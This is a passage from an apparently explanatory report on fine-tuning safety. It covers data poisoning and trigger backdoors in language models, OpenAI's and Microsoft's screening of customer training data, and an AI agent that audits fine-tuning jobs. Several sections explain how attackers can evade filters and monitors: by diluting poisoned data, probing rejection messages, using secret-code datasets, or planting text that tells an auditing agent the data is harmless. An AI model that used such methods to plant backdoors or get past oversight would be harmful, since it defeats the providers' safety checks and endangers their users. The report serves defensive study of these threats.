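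Adding good data also helps, but it can leave some misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model then looked almost normal on standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned with the Python-string prompt.

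The developer should therefore test the model outside its task with open-ended questions, then repeat those questions with the product's system prompt and format. A handful of questions asked once each could easily miss misaligned behavior. If 7.1% of answers are misaligned and each answer is independent, the developer needs 41 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. At 0.41%, the developer needs about 730.

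These steps do little against someone who wants the effect. With an open-weight model, that person can leave the flaws in and skip the tests. On a hosted service, the provider can scan the code and question the finished model, but the attacker can dilute the data until the model's answers to the standard questions look clean and use a prompt format the provider doesn't think to try. The attacker can also use data other than code. Wang and colleagues found that incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects caused more misalignment than insecure code, and that subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones.

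## Honest developers with poisoned data

An honest developer often trains on data from other people, such as users' ratings and corrections of a chatbot's answers, public datasets, or contractors' work. Third-party poisoning occurs when one of these contributors plants harmful examples in the data.

This case combines features of the two main threats. As in the accidental case, the developer wants the filter to work and is happy to discard bad data. But whoever wrote the bad examples may know about the filter and write them to evade it, as a malicious customer would.

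The standard of adequacy is a mixture too. Let D be the honest part of the data, and let A be the examples that the outsider adds, at most m of them. An adequate filter then satisfies

max E[h(D ∪ A, R)] ≤ φ

The average E is over honest datasets, and the maximum is over every A the outsider could supply and every set of prompts R that might bring out the harm. The maximum is outside the average because the outsider usually has to choose A without seeing the rest of the data. The developer can also make m smaller by taking less data from each contributor. A provider can't do this with a malicious customer, who supplies the whole dataset.

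### Whether larger models are easier to poison

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) separates three threat models. In malicious fine-tuning, someone deliberately trains a model on harmful data. In imperfect curation, there is no attacker. For example, a company wants a politically balanced news editor, but the articles it collects lean one way. In data contamination, an outsider publishes harmful material where they expect a developer to collect it. The developer is equally honest in the last two cases and may end up with an equally bad dataset, but only the outsider will change the data in response to a better filter.

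For each threat, the researchers built datasets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were bad. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured how much of the unwanted behaviour each one learned. Larger models generally learned more of it. If size made no difference, a trend this strong would appear by chance about 0.1% of the time for malicious fine-tuning, 2% for imperfect curation and 13% for contamination. The evidence was therefore weakest for contamination, the threat that involves an outsider. One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, and without it the final results were statistically significant for all three threats.

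Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute, then ran a much bigger experiment, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. It mainly concerned pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called a trigger. The intended behaviour was to produce gibberish.

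Larger models are normally trained on more text, and the largest here was trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. Yet at every size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250. Those 250 made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Every model size needed about the same number of poisoned documents, so this does not confirm that larger models are easier to poison. Souly and colleagues consider their results consistent with the 2024 finding, because a larger model's quicker learning may offset the effect of the extra clean text. But halving or doubling the clean text for the two smallest models made little difference, so the extra text may have had little effect to offset.

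Other results suggest the opposite. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over a rival in small models, then trained them on clean instructions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity depends on how far training has progressed as well as on size. None of these studies repeats the 2024 fine-tuning experiment, so the claim about size based on it is still unconfirmed. The safer conclusion is that a developer can't count on a bigger model or dataset for protection.

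### How many planted examples fine-tuning can absorb

In the 2025 study, Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, on data that taught the models to fulfil harmful requests when a trigger was present. The amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, hardly mattered. According to a curve fitted to the Llama results, a dataset 100 times larger would need only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. In another test, the backdoor switched the language of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for this to work more than 80% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset.

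One of the poisoned Llama models refused every harmful request in the test when the trigger was absent and fulfilled 96% when it was present. A developer who compared harmful compliance before and after training, without the trigger, would have seen no increase.

The researchers tried only one size of Llama and one closed model, so these experiments provide little evidence about model size. The experiments also do not show that an outsider could get the poisoned examples into a company's data, since the researchers put them there. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. In its summary of the study, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models and more complex behaviours.

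The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on what the outsider wants the model to do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a backdoor that makes a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters misuse software tools. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no attempt with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000.

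Capping the number of examples each contributor may supply is therefore better than capping their share of the data. A 1% limit allows 10 examples in a dataset of 1,000 but 1,000 in a dataset of 100,000, which could be enough for any of these backdoors. With a cap of 20 examples, an outsider who needs 90 has to control at least five contributors. Such a cap is workable for feedback from thousands of users, although fake accounts may be cheap. It doesn't work for a company with ten contractors, because they could supply only 200 examples between them. The company has to check their work instead.

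### Why a filter that works on accidents can fail here

A developer might pick a filter because it did well on Alpaca and Dolly, which nobody wrote to get past it. An outside contributor who knows which filter the developer uses may be able to test examples privately and submit only those that pass. The developer's honesty doesn't prevent this, because the filter's score depends on the examples, which the contributor chose.

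Many developers also select data for quality, keeping the examples that a scoring model rates as well written or informative. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, found that this removes many openly harmful examples but keeps some that look good and still weaken safety. Damaging examples that looked harmless scored about the same as ordinary data, so a cutoff strict enough to remove them would also discard a lot of useful material. When the researchers designed examples with the selection in mind, over 90% of those based on harmful material remained after 90% of the data was discarded.

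Looking for unusual examples did not work well either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three anomaly detectors and an AI judge of data quality, in several configurations, on 5,040 honest examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

A filter can also catch many of the planted examples and still leave enough for a backdoor to work. If someone plants 1,000 and the filter removes half, the remaining 500 would probably be too few for the backdoor in *SilentCall*, but they are several times the number that changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's language. Removing half the planted examples may therefore do nothing against a backdoor, whereas removing half the risky examples should at least reduce the damage from accidental erosion.

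One disadvantage for the outsider, as Anthropic points out, is that they have to commit to their examples first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model with methods the outsider didn't foresee. A malicious customer, by contrast, can revise a rejected file and try again. Contractors can also learn what to change if the client returns unsatisfactory work with comments, so a developer who suspects poisoning should probably not explain exactly what made an example suspicious.

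### Tracing data to its source

The developer has data provenance, a record of where each example came from and who has changed it since, which no filter can extract from the text. Guidance from the NSA (2025), the FBI and other American and Australian agencies treats maliciously modified data as one of three main risks to the data behind AI systems, and recommends provenance tracking and digital signatures. A signature can confirm who supplied a file and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest contributor can still sign bad data. Accepting only trusted sources helps, though *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it is hard to make sure they are reliable and that good data is scarce.

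Provenance is most useful once somebody has found a bad example. Suppose an outsider has planted 50 bad examples in a dataset of 100,000, and a reviewer who can recognise them reads 6,000 examples at random. The reviewer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, but will find only three on average. The other 47 stay in the data unless the developer has provenance records and can check everything the same contributor supplied.

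A provider usually can't do this, because it receives the finished dataset without its history. A customer could upload the contributor records as well, but the provider couldn't tell real records from invented ones. Even the developer may not know who wrote each example in a public dataset, if the people who compiled it kept no record.

### Leaving a source out

A developer who knows the sources can also leave out one source at a time, retrain the model, and see whether a suspicious behaviour disappears. This takes a lot of compute, since 20 sources with three runs each, plus three runs on the full data, come to 63 training runs. It also works only for behaviour that the developer already knows how to bring out. If the tests don't contain the trigger, the model will look normal with or without the poisoned source.

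Training the model itself to identify the source takes less computation. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each dataset a tag and trained two models to output the right tag when a developer asks. The models identified the correct dataset about 96% of the time. A small separate classifier did slightly better, at about 98%, but its accuracy fell sharply on some data when the answers were single letters. The five datasets covered quite different subjects, so contractors who all write the same kind of answer would presumably be harder to tell apart.

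Developers who save money by training on the suspect source alone can miss the problem. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples that were supposed to make it answer one group of users in German. Training on these examples alone had no effect. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered those users in German 72% of the time. They suggest that the contrast with clean examples teaches the model to connect the behaviour with the cue that only the poisoned examples contain.

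Leaving out a source can also mislead the developer here. The model learned the backdoor only from the clean and poisoned examples together, so removing either source would make the behaviour disappear, and the developer could blame an innocent contributor. The developer still has to read the data from both. These experiments used small models and poisoned data that the researchers built for the purpose, so nobody knows how often this happens by itself.

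In the same experiments, the effect vanished in all nine settings the researchers tried when they deleted the cue from every example. As a precaution, a developer could therefore remove user names, templates and other marks specific to one source, and keep the provenance records in a separate file. Clarke and colleagues propose something similar for data from several sources but have not tested it as a defence.

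Once the developer has found a bad source, removing part of it may not be enough. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and as many ordinary conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 28.5% of the time. Deleting half of the bad advice lowered this only to 26.3%, while replacing the same half with correct answers lowered it to 14.1%. Kowal and colleagues found that deletion can do more if it removes the examples with the most influence, but Epifano's attempt to locate the bad examples by their influence failed a test on new data. That method also took about 12 hours on a high-end processor and 20 further training runs to check. An AI judge that read the answers cost a few dollars and chose better examples to correct.

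Correction requires a person or another model that can supply the right answers. Epifano also did not test whether a trigger could still bring back the misalignment, so a developer who suspects that a contributor poisoned the data deliberately has more reason to drop everything that person supplied.

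## Screening of customer data by OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft both check customers' training data before fine-tuning and test the model afterwards. Unlike a company cleaning its own data, they can't ask the person who wrote a suspicious example what it is for.

### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure. An undated Microsoft document covering GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 describes one check before training and another before deployment, the step that makes a finished model available for use.

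The first check runs automatically when the customer imports the data. It looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if any of these is found above a set severity. The second check simulates conversations with the trained model and measures how often the responses contain the same kinds of content. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model. Microsoft names the categories that failed, suggests that the customer review the data and resubmit the job, and does not charge for the training run.

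Customers cannot change the thresholds for either check. Some organisations are allowed to loosen the content filters on a deployed model's prompts and answers, but those settings do not affect these checks.

The second check is more useful against accidental safety loss. If a customer trains on a dataset like Alpaca, the file contains almost nothing for the first check to find, but simulated conversations could still show that the model has started to help with violent requests. The conversations may well miss other damage, because malware, fraud and political campaigning, where the 2023 models were often weakest, don't fit naturally into Microsoft's four categories, and neither does insecure code.

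The test also compares the model with a fixed limit, not with the original model. If the limit were 5%, a model whose rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5% to 4.5% would get the same "deployable" verdict as an unchanged model, and an honest customer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### OpenAI's checks from 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, its announcement described only a check on the data. OpenAI said it passed training files through its public moderation tool and a second system that used GPT-4. This screening flagged none of the 100 explicitly harmful examples in the 2023 experiments.

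A year later, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) also promised continuous automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitoring of how customers used them. Any developer with a paid account could use the fine-tuning service.

According to the June 2026 version of *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for customers, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories after training. Several, such as violence, sexual content, hate and instructions for self-harm, overlap with Microsoft's. Others cover propaganda, sensitive data, threatening harassment and advice on committing illicit acts. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples fail in any one category.

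Customers can see the results for each category, and OpenAI suggests using them to decide what to retrain. It says customers can find ideas for what data to add in its Model Spec, a published set of rules for how its models should behave. It also tells customers to run their own tests, because OpenAI's tests may not cover everything that matters for a particular product.

OpenAI's list should catch more of the damage seen in 2023 than Microsoft's. Requests for help with fraud would presumably count as illicit, and some political material would count as propaganda. But the list still has no category for code with security flaws, so a model trained on insecure code would fail only if the damage spread to one of the subjects OpenAI tests.

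OpenAI can also check the customer. According to its *API Organization Verification*, as of October 2026, OpenAI may require verification before granting access to certain products or models. For an identity check, a person shows an original government ID and sometimes takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. For a business check, the business provides its legal name and address, its business documents, and information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI's products. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the business for risk. OpenAI does not explain individual decisions.

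With that limit, an attacker who needed 15 accounts would also need 15 people willing to show their documents, or some convincing forgeries.

For most of the service's history, though, this obstacle seems to have protected only part of it. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* limited reinforcement fine-tuning to verified organisations. In this method, the customer supplies a program or model that grades answers, and training favours those with high grades. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses example answers, did not require verification. McKay's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* reported that it was open to every paid tier for GPT-4.1 nano, released for fine-tuning on the same day. All the experiments on OpenAI's service described so far used the ordinary method.

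### What a provider can and cannot verify

A provider can read every example in the customer's file and run any classifier on it. Researchers have repeatedly got past such screening, in one case with examples that Stanford HAI describes as not explicitly harmful. A closer reading might catch more, but the provider has to rely on the customer's account of where the examples came from.

The provider also holds the model before and after training, so it can give both versions the same prompts and measure how the responses change, though this would miss a backdoor unless the prompts included its trigger. The provider can also calculate gradient and activation scores, but neither company's customer documents mention such scores.

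A provider can also look at the account's history, which can include payments, identity checks, earlier jobs and earlier rejections. This history is hard to interpret because an attacker probing the filter and an honest customer trying to repair a file will both respond to a rejection by changing a few lines and submitting the file again. A provider might reasonably become suspicious after the thirtieth version, but a limit of three would stop many honest customers.

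Once the model is in use, the provider can watch what people ask it to do. Microsoft looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its rules, then selects a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models do the first review, and employees may do a second. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.

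That timetable is lenient toward a business with a few badly behaved users. Such a business can attach an optional identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI block one person without blocking everyone. A warning after repeated violations may come too late to stop an attacker who needs only a few answers. The procedure applies to GPT-5 and later models, whereas the June 2026 guide lists only the older GPT-4.1 models for ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI says that it monitors use of fine-tuned models, but it describes this monitoring in less detail.

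No check reveals the customer's purpose directly. An attacker can state a plausible intended use on the business form. A registered company may have a malicious employee, and a student with harmless plans may have no business records. Later use is probably the best evidence of purpose, since a model used for six months to answer questions about parcel deliveries was probably built for that. But the provider gets this evidence only after releasing the model.

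The provider can refuse to deploy an unsafe model without knowing the customer's purpose. But when the same examples could serve a good or bad purpose, the provider has to either block honest customers or trust dishonest ones.

### The cost to privacy

Companies fine-tune models on support calls, medical notes, contracts and other material that they may have promised to keep confidential. Closer inspection exposes more of this material to the provider's systems or employees.

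Microsoft tries to limit the exposure of customer data. According to its document on the two checks, it runs them in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's Azure service. It does not store training data for the checks and keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. Microsoft also promises not to give the data to OpenAI or to use it to train general-purpose models without permission. The uploaded file stays in the customer's storage, and the customer can delete it at any time.

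These protections are sensible, but they also limit what Microsoft can learn. If researchers later discovered that a certain kind of dataset creates a backdoor, a provider that had kept copies could search its old jobs for the affected models. Microsoft would have only the verdicts from its checks and any files customers had left in storage, and an attacker would presumably have deleted theirs. If Microsoft keeps its promise not to share data, a file Microsoft has rejected would also look new to OpenAI.

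Monitoring of later use involves a similar trade-off. Microsoft's human reviewers can see prompts and answers only when the monitoring system has flagged them or they are part of a suspicious pattern. The reviewers retrieve individual requests from secure workstations with a manager's approval. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

Customers with very sensitive data can apply to opt out of human review. Microsoft acknowledges that it may then detect abuse less accurately. Automated review can continue, and if it finds severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask them to turn human review back on. A hospital has good reasons to want this exemption, and an attacker would want it too, but would first have to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria.

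Identity checks also intrude on customers' privacy. In reply to OpenAI's announcement of reinforcement fine-tuning, one developer wrote that they didn't want to hand over government ID and hoped to get access some other way, because "the risk is a smidge too high". Some honest customers will leave rather than comply, and the checks may not deter an attacker who has a stolen or borrowed identity.

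### Honest customers with rejected jobs

Customers have posted about rejections on both companies' public forums. These posts cannot show how often the checks are wrong, because people whose jobs succeed have little reason to post and readers cannot inspect the data to see whether it was harmless. The posts are still useful for showing the different ways an honest customer can get stuck.

Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a classifier whose training data included violent material. Microsoft's check found violence in the validation file, which holds data set aside to measure progress during training. The error message reads "violence (70)", which probably means 70 lines. Ayala says the classifier needs those lines, so deleting them would defeat the purpose of training it. The organisation already had approval to change the content filters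 on its deployed models, and Ayala asked whether that approval could extend to the training check. No answer is posted under the question.

A model has to see violent text to learn to label it. If every response in the file is a label, training on it seems unlikely to make the model write threats, though the results on harmless data show that this needs testing. Microsoft's second check could test it, but the job never reached that check because the first one rejected the data. A person reading the file could probably tell in a few minutes what it was for, but that person would be an employee reading the customer's data, which the current arrangement avoids.

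Other customers tried to clean their files before uploading them. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a 2025 thread, a customer ran every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool and reported first that it flagged nothing, then that it flagged hardly anything. OpenAI's fine-tuning check rejected the file anyway. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* used a very strict cutoff, treating any score above 0.001 as a problem, and still found nothing. OpenAI had accepted the same dataset for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, so the check apparently varies with the model.

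These files may not have been as clean as the customers thought. The public tool missed most of the explicitly harmful examples in the 2023 experiments, so passing it is weak evidence that a file is clean. OpenAI's rejection message also gives a second possible reason, that the file "attempts to create model outputs" that break its policies. A dataset could do this without containing any objectionable examples, roughly as the identity-changing examples from 2023 did. A fine-tuning check that looks for such effects should sometimes reject files that the public tool passes.

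An honest customer would naturally try the public moderation tool first, but it is a poor guide to whether the data will pass the real check. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) describes the same problem at Microsoft, with a dataset that included dialogue from films and television. Cohen removed everything that OpenAI's tool flagged, but Microsoft's check still found violence. The two companies use different checks, so there was no particular reason for the results to agree.

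Repair can also remove most of the dataset. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer describes removing every line that scored above 0.001 in any category, then deleting a few more by hand because they mentioned politics. The file shrank from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it. OpenAI's minimum is 10 examples, but its guide recommends starting with 50, so the accepted file was probably too small to be much use.

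A dataset that once passed the safety tests can also fail later, even with the same training settings. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into step-by-step plans for analysing it. The new model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had previously passed, using the same random seed and other settings, and that model failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this and that the customer could retry in a day or two. The fault was therefore probably in OpenAI's system.

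In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several customers report that the safety test itself crashed after training finished. At least two said their data was unrelated to the categories named in the error, or complained of the same fault across several models. They received the same reply about an update, but the problem persisted, according to a later post. Blocking a model when its safety test breaks is the cautious choice, but some honest customers will lose access for reasons unrelated to their data.

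Even a test that works properly can give different results for the same model, because the model's answers vary. Suppose a category has 100 test prompts and a model fails if more than five answers are unacceptable. A model that gives an unacceptable answer 4% of the time will fail about 21% of the time. A model that gives one 8% of the time will pass about 18% of the time. If its owner can have it tested five times, the chance of at least one pass is about 63%. OpenAI's guide doesn't give its thresholds or the number of prompts, so the real error rates could be much higher or lower.

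Testing more categories catches more kinds of harm but also creates more chances to block an acceptable model by mistake. If the test for each category wrongly failed 1% of acceptable models, and the mistakes were independent, 13 categories would block about 12% of them and four would block about 4%. OpenAI's categories overlap, so its mistakes would tend to occur together and the total would be lower.

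### What a rejection message reveals

Cohen's main practical complaint was that Microsoft did not say which rows had failed. Ayala's error message, from four months later, includes a count and a heading for sample line numbers, although no numbers appear after the heading in the post. Microsoft may have made its messages more helpful in the meantime.

Line numbers save an honest customer a lot of work. If a single line in a file of 1,000 causes the rejection, a customer who has the line number can find and fix it immediately. If the provider says only whether the file passed, the customer can submit half the file and keep halving whichever part contains the bad line. That takes about ten submissions, and every half that passes may start a training job that the customer has to pay for. If the provider rejects files only when they have too many bad lines, as OpenAI's message suggests, the search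 is even harder.

An attacker can learn from the same message. If the message only says that a file of 1,000 examples was rejected, the attacker learns that something in it was unacceptable. If it lists every flagged line, the attacker also learns which lines passed. They could then upload many versions of the same harmful example, see which wording the filter misses, and write the next file in that style. After enough uploads, they could train a rough copy of the filter and test new examples privately. Listing only a sample of the flagged lines reveals less, since an unlisted line may still have failed.

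OpenAI's category results after training are less detailed, but they also help with evasion. If an attacker's model passes the hate and violence categories but fails illicit advice, the attacker knows to add refusals on subjects in that category, except for the requests they want the model to answer. An honest customer would also add refusals, as OpenAI recommends, but would want them to apply to every harmful request, including ones that OpenAI doesn't test.

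Vague messages slow an attacker down, but they probably hurt honest customers more. The attacker can generate a new dataset after each rejection, while Ayala has only the data that the classifier needs. A provider could instead give line numbers to customers whose identity it has verified, and a shorter message to everyone else. It could also offer human review to customers willing to let someone read the file. Both measures would cost money, and neither would stop an attacker who had passed the identity check, but they would give honest customers an alternative to guessing.

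The free retries are easier to change. Microsoft does not charge for a model that fails its second check, which is fair to a customer when the failure is due to the customer's mistake or Microsoft's. But this policy also gives an attacker a full training run and a test result for free. Charging only after the first few failures would preserve most of the benefit for honest customers.

### The closure of OpenAI's service

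OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. It stopped accepting new organisations on May 7, 2026, and from July 2 it also barred those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes one of these models on the last possible day will have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

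*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. None of the quoted passages mentions safety. One customer guessed that the company was short of processors, but offered no evidence, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* on OpenAI's forum.

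The closure also affects attackers. Since May, an attacker has needed access to an organisation that had already used the service, and since July, to one that was still running a fine-tuned model. After January 6, the self-serve route will be closed to everyone, including responsible companies.

Microsoft still lets customers fine-tune some of OpenAI's models. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) told existing customers that they could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the fine-tuned versions until March 31, 2027. Customers can train the GPT-4.1 models until Microsoft retires the base model, and can run their fine-tuned versions for another year. In May, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 to what it calls gated general availability, which presumably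 means that customers need approval.

When OpenAI announced that it was closing its fine-tuning service, Sawers noted that Google still offered fine-tuning of its Gemini models and that Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude. Honest customers will probably choose between these services on price and quality, but an attacker can look for the one with the weakest checks, or avoid provider checks entirely by downloading an open-weight model.

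## Auditing a whole fine-tuning job

An auditor who looks at the whole job can use the customer's file to decide how to test the finished model. If many training examples start with the same odd instruction, for instance, the auditor can give that instruction to the finished model and see what changes. OpenAI's and Microsoft's customer documents don't mention using the file this way.

Checking examples one at a time also has a more basic limit. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that a dataset can be harmful as a whole even when every example in it is acceptable.

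Such checks can also flag the wrong examples. Egler and colleagues hid 10 attack examples among 990 from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ordinary requests and helpful answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer but none of the attack examples.

### How the auditing agent works

Egler and colleagues gave the audit to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools and decide for itself what to do next. The model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with written instructions but no special training. It had up to six tools:

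- reading the training data, one example at a time
- requesting a summary of the whole dataset from a cheaper model, which goes through it 100 examples at a time
- putting the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning
- running HEx-PHI, the set of harmful requests from 2023
- running HEx-PHI with changes, such as a system prompt copied from the training data
- writing and running Python code

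The agent investigates until it has enough evidence, then writes a report and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. Its instructions reserve 9 and 10 for severe and systematic safety failures.

The modified test is important because many attacked models look fairly safe in the ordinary one. In one audit, a model trained on the obedient-identity dataset from 2023 complied with 10% of the harmful requests under a normal system prompt and 84% under the system prompt from the training data. The original model still complied with none under the training prompt. For the model trained on 10 attack examples hidden among 990 others, the same change of prompt raised the rate from 2% to 51%. An auditor who hadn't read the data would not have known which prompt to try.

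Two of the attacks taught a model to read and write in a secret code. The agent worked out the code from the training examples, used it to ask the model harmful questions, and decoded the answers.

The trial covered eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes. All used OpenAI models and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and all had passed the service's checks. The attacks were the ones above, plus insecure code with and without a trigger, and number sequences written by a misaligned model. The harmless jobs used Alpaca, HelpSteer, protein sequences labelled with diseases, text in Kashmiri, and the teaching version of the insecure-code dataset. With each set of tools, the agent audited every job 20 times, for 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs.

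### A result that depends on one audit

The provider flags every job whose risk score reaches a chosen threshold. The table gives the share of attack audits that the agent flagged at thresholds with three different false positive rates.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HEx-PHI test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
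| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions and modified test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all the tools, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate but only 6.2% with no false positives. The whole difference comes from one of the 100 harmless audits. At a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 attack audits and that one harmless audit. To avoid that false positive, the provider would have to raise the threshold to 10, which only 10 attack audits reached. If the harmless audit had scored 8, the full set of tools would have had the best result in every column.

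The trial therefore can't establish which tools a provider should use, and it gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and these audits were not independent, since they covered only five jobs. Auditing the Alpaca job 20 times measures how much the agent's scores vary, but gives little evidence of how it would score another customer's data. The researchers also set the thresholds using the same audits they used to measure detection, which tends to make detection look better than it is. However, they deliberately chose some difficult harmless jobs, and a file of ordinary support calls might well get lower scores.

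Combining several audits seems to help. Egler and colleagues had a second agent read the reports from 10 separate audits, investigate further and give the final score. With access only to the data and the ability to query the models, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A single audit with these tools cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so the combined version should cost roughly a tenth as much as the training, which a provider could probably afford.

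An attacker's chances are better than the 56.2% detection rate suggests, because that rate is an average over eight attacks. The agent caught the number sequences least often, and an attacker who knew this would choose that method or look for a better one. Repeated attempts also help, because the agent can give the same job different scores on different days. If each audit independently caught an attack 56.2% of the time, an attacker who submitted three jobs would have an 82% chance of getting at least one through. The provider can partly counter repeated attempts by keeping a record of flagged files and refusing to audit them again.

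Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent with misleading training examples and failed, but they expect a skilled attacker might succeed. Such an attacker could use data the agent can't interpret, or insert text to tell it that the dataset is harmless. The trial did not include an adaptive attacker.

### Ten attacks among 10,000 jobs

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are attacks. At a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the agent catches about 5.6 attacks and flags about 100 of the 9,990 honest jobs. Only about 5% of the flagged jobs are attacks.

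In general, if a share π of jobs are attacks, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then the share of flagged jobs that are attacks is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. When attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. An agent that caught all 10 attacks would still be wrong about 91% of the jobs it flagged. If it caught only 56.2% of the attacks but had a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would be wrong about roughly 64% of the jobs it flagged.

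For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.056%, or one honest job in 1,800. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a provider would need to audit about 5,300 different honest jobs without a false alarm, whereas Egler and colleagues had five. The share of flags that are right also depends on the assumed number of attacks. With 100 attacks among the 10,000 jobs, about 36% of the flags would be right even at a 1% false positive rate.

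The effect of these errors depends on what the provider does with a flag. If an employee spends two hours on each flag, the provider pays for about 210 hours of work, or 38 hours for every attack it finds. A large company could afford that, but its employees would also read the data of about 100 honest customers.

A warning is less burdensome, and it could help an honest customer whose model has a real problem. But it would also help attackers, as a detailed rejection message would.

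Automatic bans would be hard to justify because the provider would ban about 18 honest customers for each attacker. A company that had built a product on the service could suddenly lose that product, while an attacker might only need to open another account. Human review before a ban would help but might not be enough. If reviewers recognised 90% of the flagged attacks and mistook 5% of the flagged honest customers for attackers, the provider would ban about five attackers and five honest customers.

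None of these responses affects the other 4.4 attacks, which the agent didn't flag.

### Honest jobs that make a model unsafe

Some of the "harmless" fine-tunes in the trial made the model less safe, and the agent noticed this. But the calculations so far count every flag on an honest job as a mistake.

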